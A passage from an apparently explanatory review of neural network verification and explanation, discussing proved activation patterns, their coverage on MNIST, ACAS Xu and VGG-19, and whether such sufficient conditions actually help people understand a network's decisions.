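| 99% | 959 | 0 |
| 95% | 456 | 0 |
| 90% | 126 | 0 |

Marabou proved that the network assigns class 1 to every image that follows the 99% pattern. This single condition therefore covers 84% of the test images of the digit, and the paper describes it as a candidate for a machine-checkable definition of a 1. However, the definition reflects how the network classifies images rather than how a person would, so an image that looks like noise would also count as a 1 if it followed the pattern.

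Geng and colleagues' shorter patterns cover more of the data. On a breast cancer dataset, shortening the pattern for one class from 102 neurons to 31 raised its coverage of the test data from 81% to 95%. For ACAS Xu, they plotted a two-dimensional slice of the region with the advisory "weak left" and how much of it each specification covers. Neighbourhoods of three reference points covered 4%, and the pattern common to those points covered 11%. A pattern learned from the whole region covered 26%, or 32% after shortening.

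### Whether the conditions explain anything

These results show that a condition can be correct and cover a lot of data, but they don't show that a person learns anything from it. Wu, Li and colleagues leave for future work the question of how useful their explanations are to humans. The experts' comments on ACAS Xu are better evidence, but they concern a few selected properties of a network with five meaningful inputs.

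The 3,600 ACAS Xu conditions are too many for anyone to read, yet they account for only about 5% of the support of one layer pattern. The number matters less for explaining a single decision, which takes only one condition. To describe a whole class, Marzari and colleagues prefer a small set of boxes, which they consider easier to interpret, but they count the boxes and don't measure how well people understand them.

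Pixels cause a different problem, because a range for one pixel means little on its own. Drawing the boxes as images helps, but two images of a box show only two of its 2⁷⁸⁴ corners. Layer patterns use far fewer quantities, but someone still has to work out what each neuron responds to. Geng and colleagues expect shorter patterns to be easier to interpret, but leave interpreting them for later.

A region's volume can also be a poor guide to how many realistic inputs it contains. A large box in pixel space may contain almost no realistic photographs or handwriting. The flat ACAS Xu boxes have zero volume but may contain realistic encounters. Support is a better measure of how often an explanation applies, provided that the data resemble the inputs in use.

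The most basic objection is that a sufficient condition does not explain why the network decided as it did. For the input (1, −1), these three conditions are all sufficient: the lower right quarter of the square, the pattern "v11 on, v12 off", and the exact preimage. A reader given only the first might conclude that x1 has to be positive, but (−0.5, −1) also belongs to class 1. Requiring a minimal explanation doesn't always leave just one, since the table for (1, 0) includes a case with two equally minimal explanations.

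Counterexamples answer part of this objection, because they show changes that matter. A necessary condition also helps: every input of class 1 satisfies x1 > x2, so x1 ≤ x2 is enough to explain why an input is not in class 1. The exact preimage, x1 > x2 and 3·x1 > 7·x2, gives both kinds of information, but few networks have a preimage with such a short description.

The size of an explanation can be useful even if nobody reads the condition itself. Wu, Li and colleagues found that misclassified images tend to have larger explanations, and that explanation size separates MNIST digits from unrelated images better than the network's confidence does. But computing the size took an average of 42 seconds per image for their convolutional MNIST network, whereas the network produces its confidence along with the prediction.

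Skipping layers is another such use. In Gopinath and colleagues' MNIST test, doing this with unproved patterns lowered accuracy from 99.43% to 99.03%, which means about 70% more errors. With proved patterns, the program would always return the same class as the full network. Patterns at a later pooling layer reduced accuracy less but also saved less time, because fewer layers remained to skip.

### Larger networks and learned features

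For larger networks, the evidence comes from data instead of proofs. Geng and colleagues estimated patterns for the 8,192 neurons in the fully connected layers of VGG-19, an image classifier trained on photographs. The patterns covered about 40% of the training images of their classes. To test whether the patterns capture what the network uses, they compared heatmaps of the image regions that most affect the prediction, with and without the neurons outside the pattern. The heatmaps hardly changed, which suggests that the pattern includes the relevant neurons, but the test doesn't show what those neurons represent.

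They also used two attacks to generate misclassified versions of each selected image, 100 per attack, and none followed the pattern of the original class. The attacks aimed only to change the prediction, so the test does not show whether an attacker who also tried to match the pattern would succeed.

*Towards Reliable Neural Specifications* names transformers as a goal for future work. The Prophecy rules for CLIP concern a much larger model than the ones in the proofs, and the rules for learned features such as "line" use terms that a reader understands. However, only data supports either set of rules.
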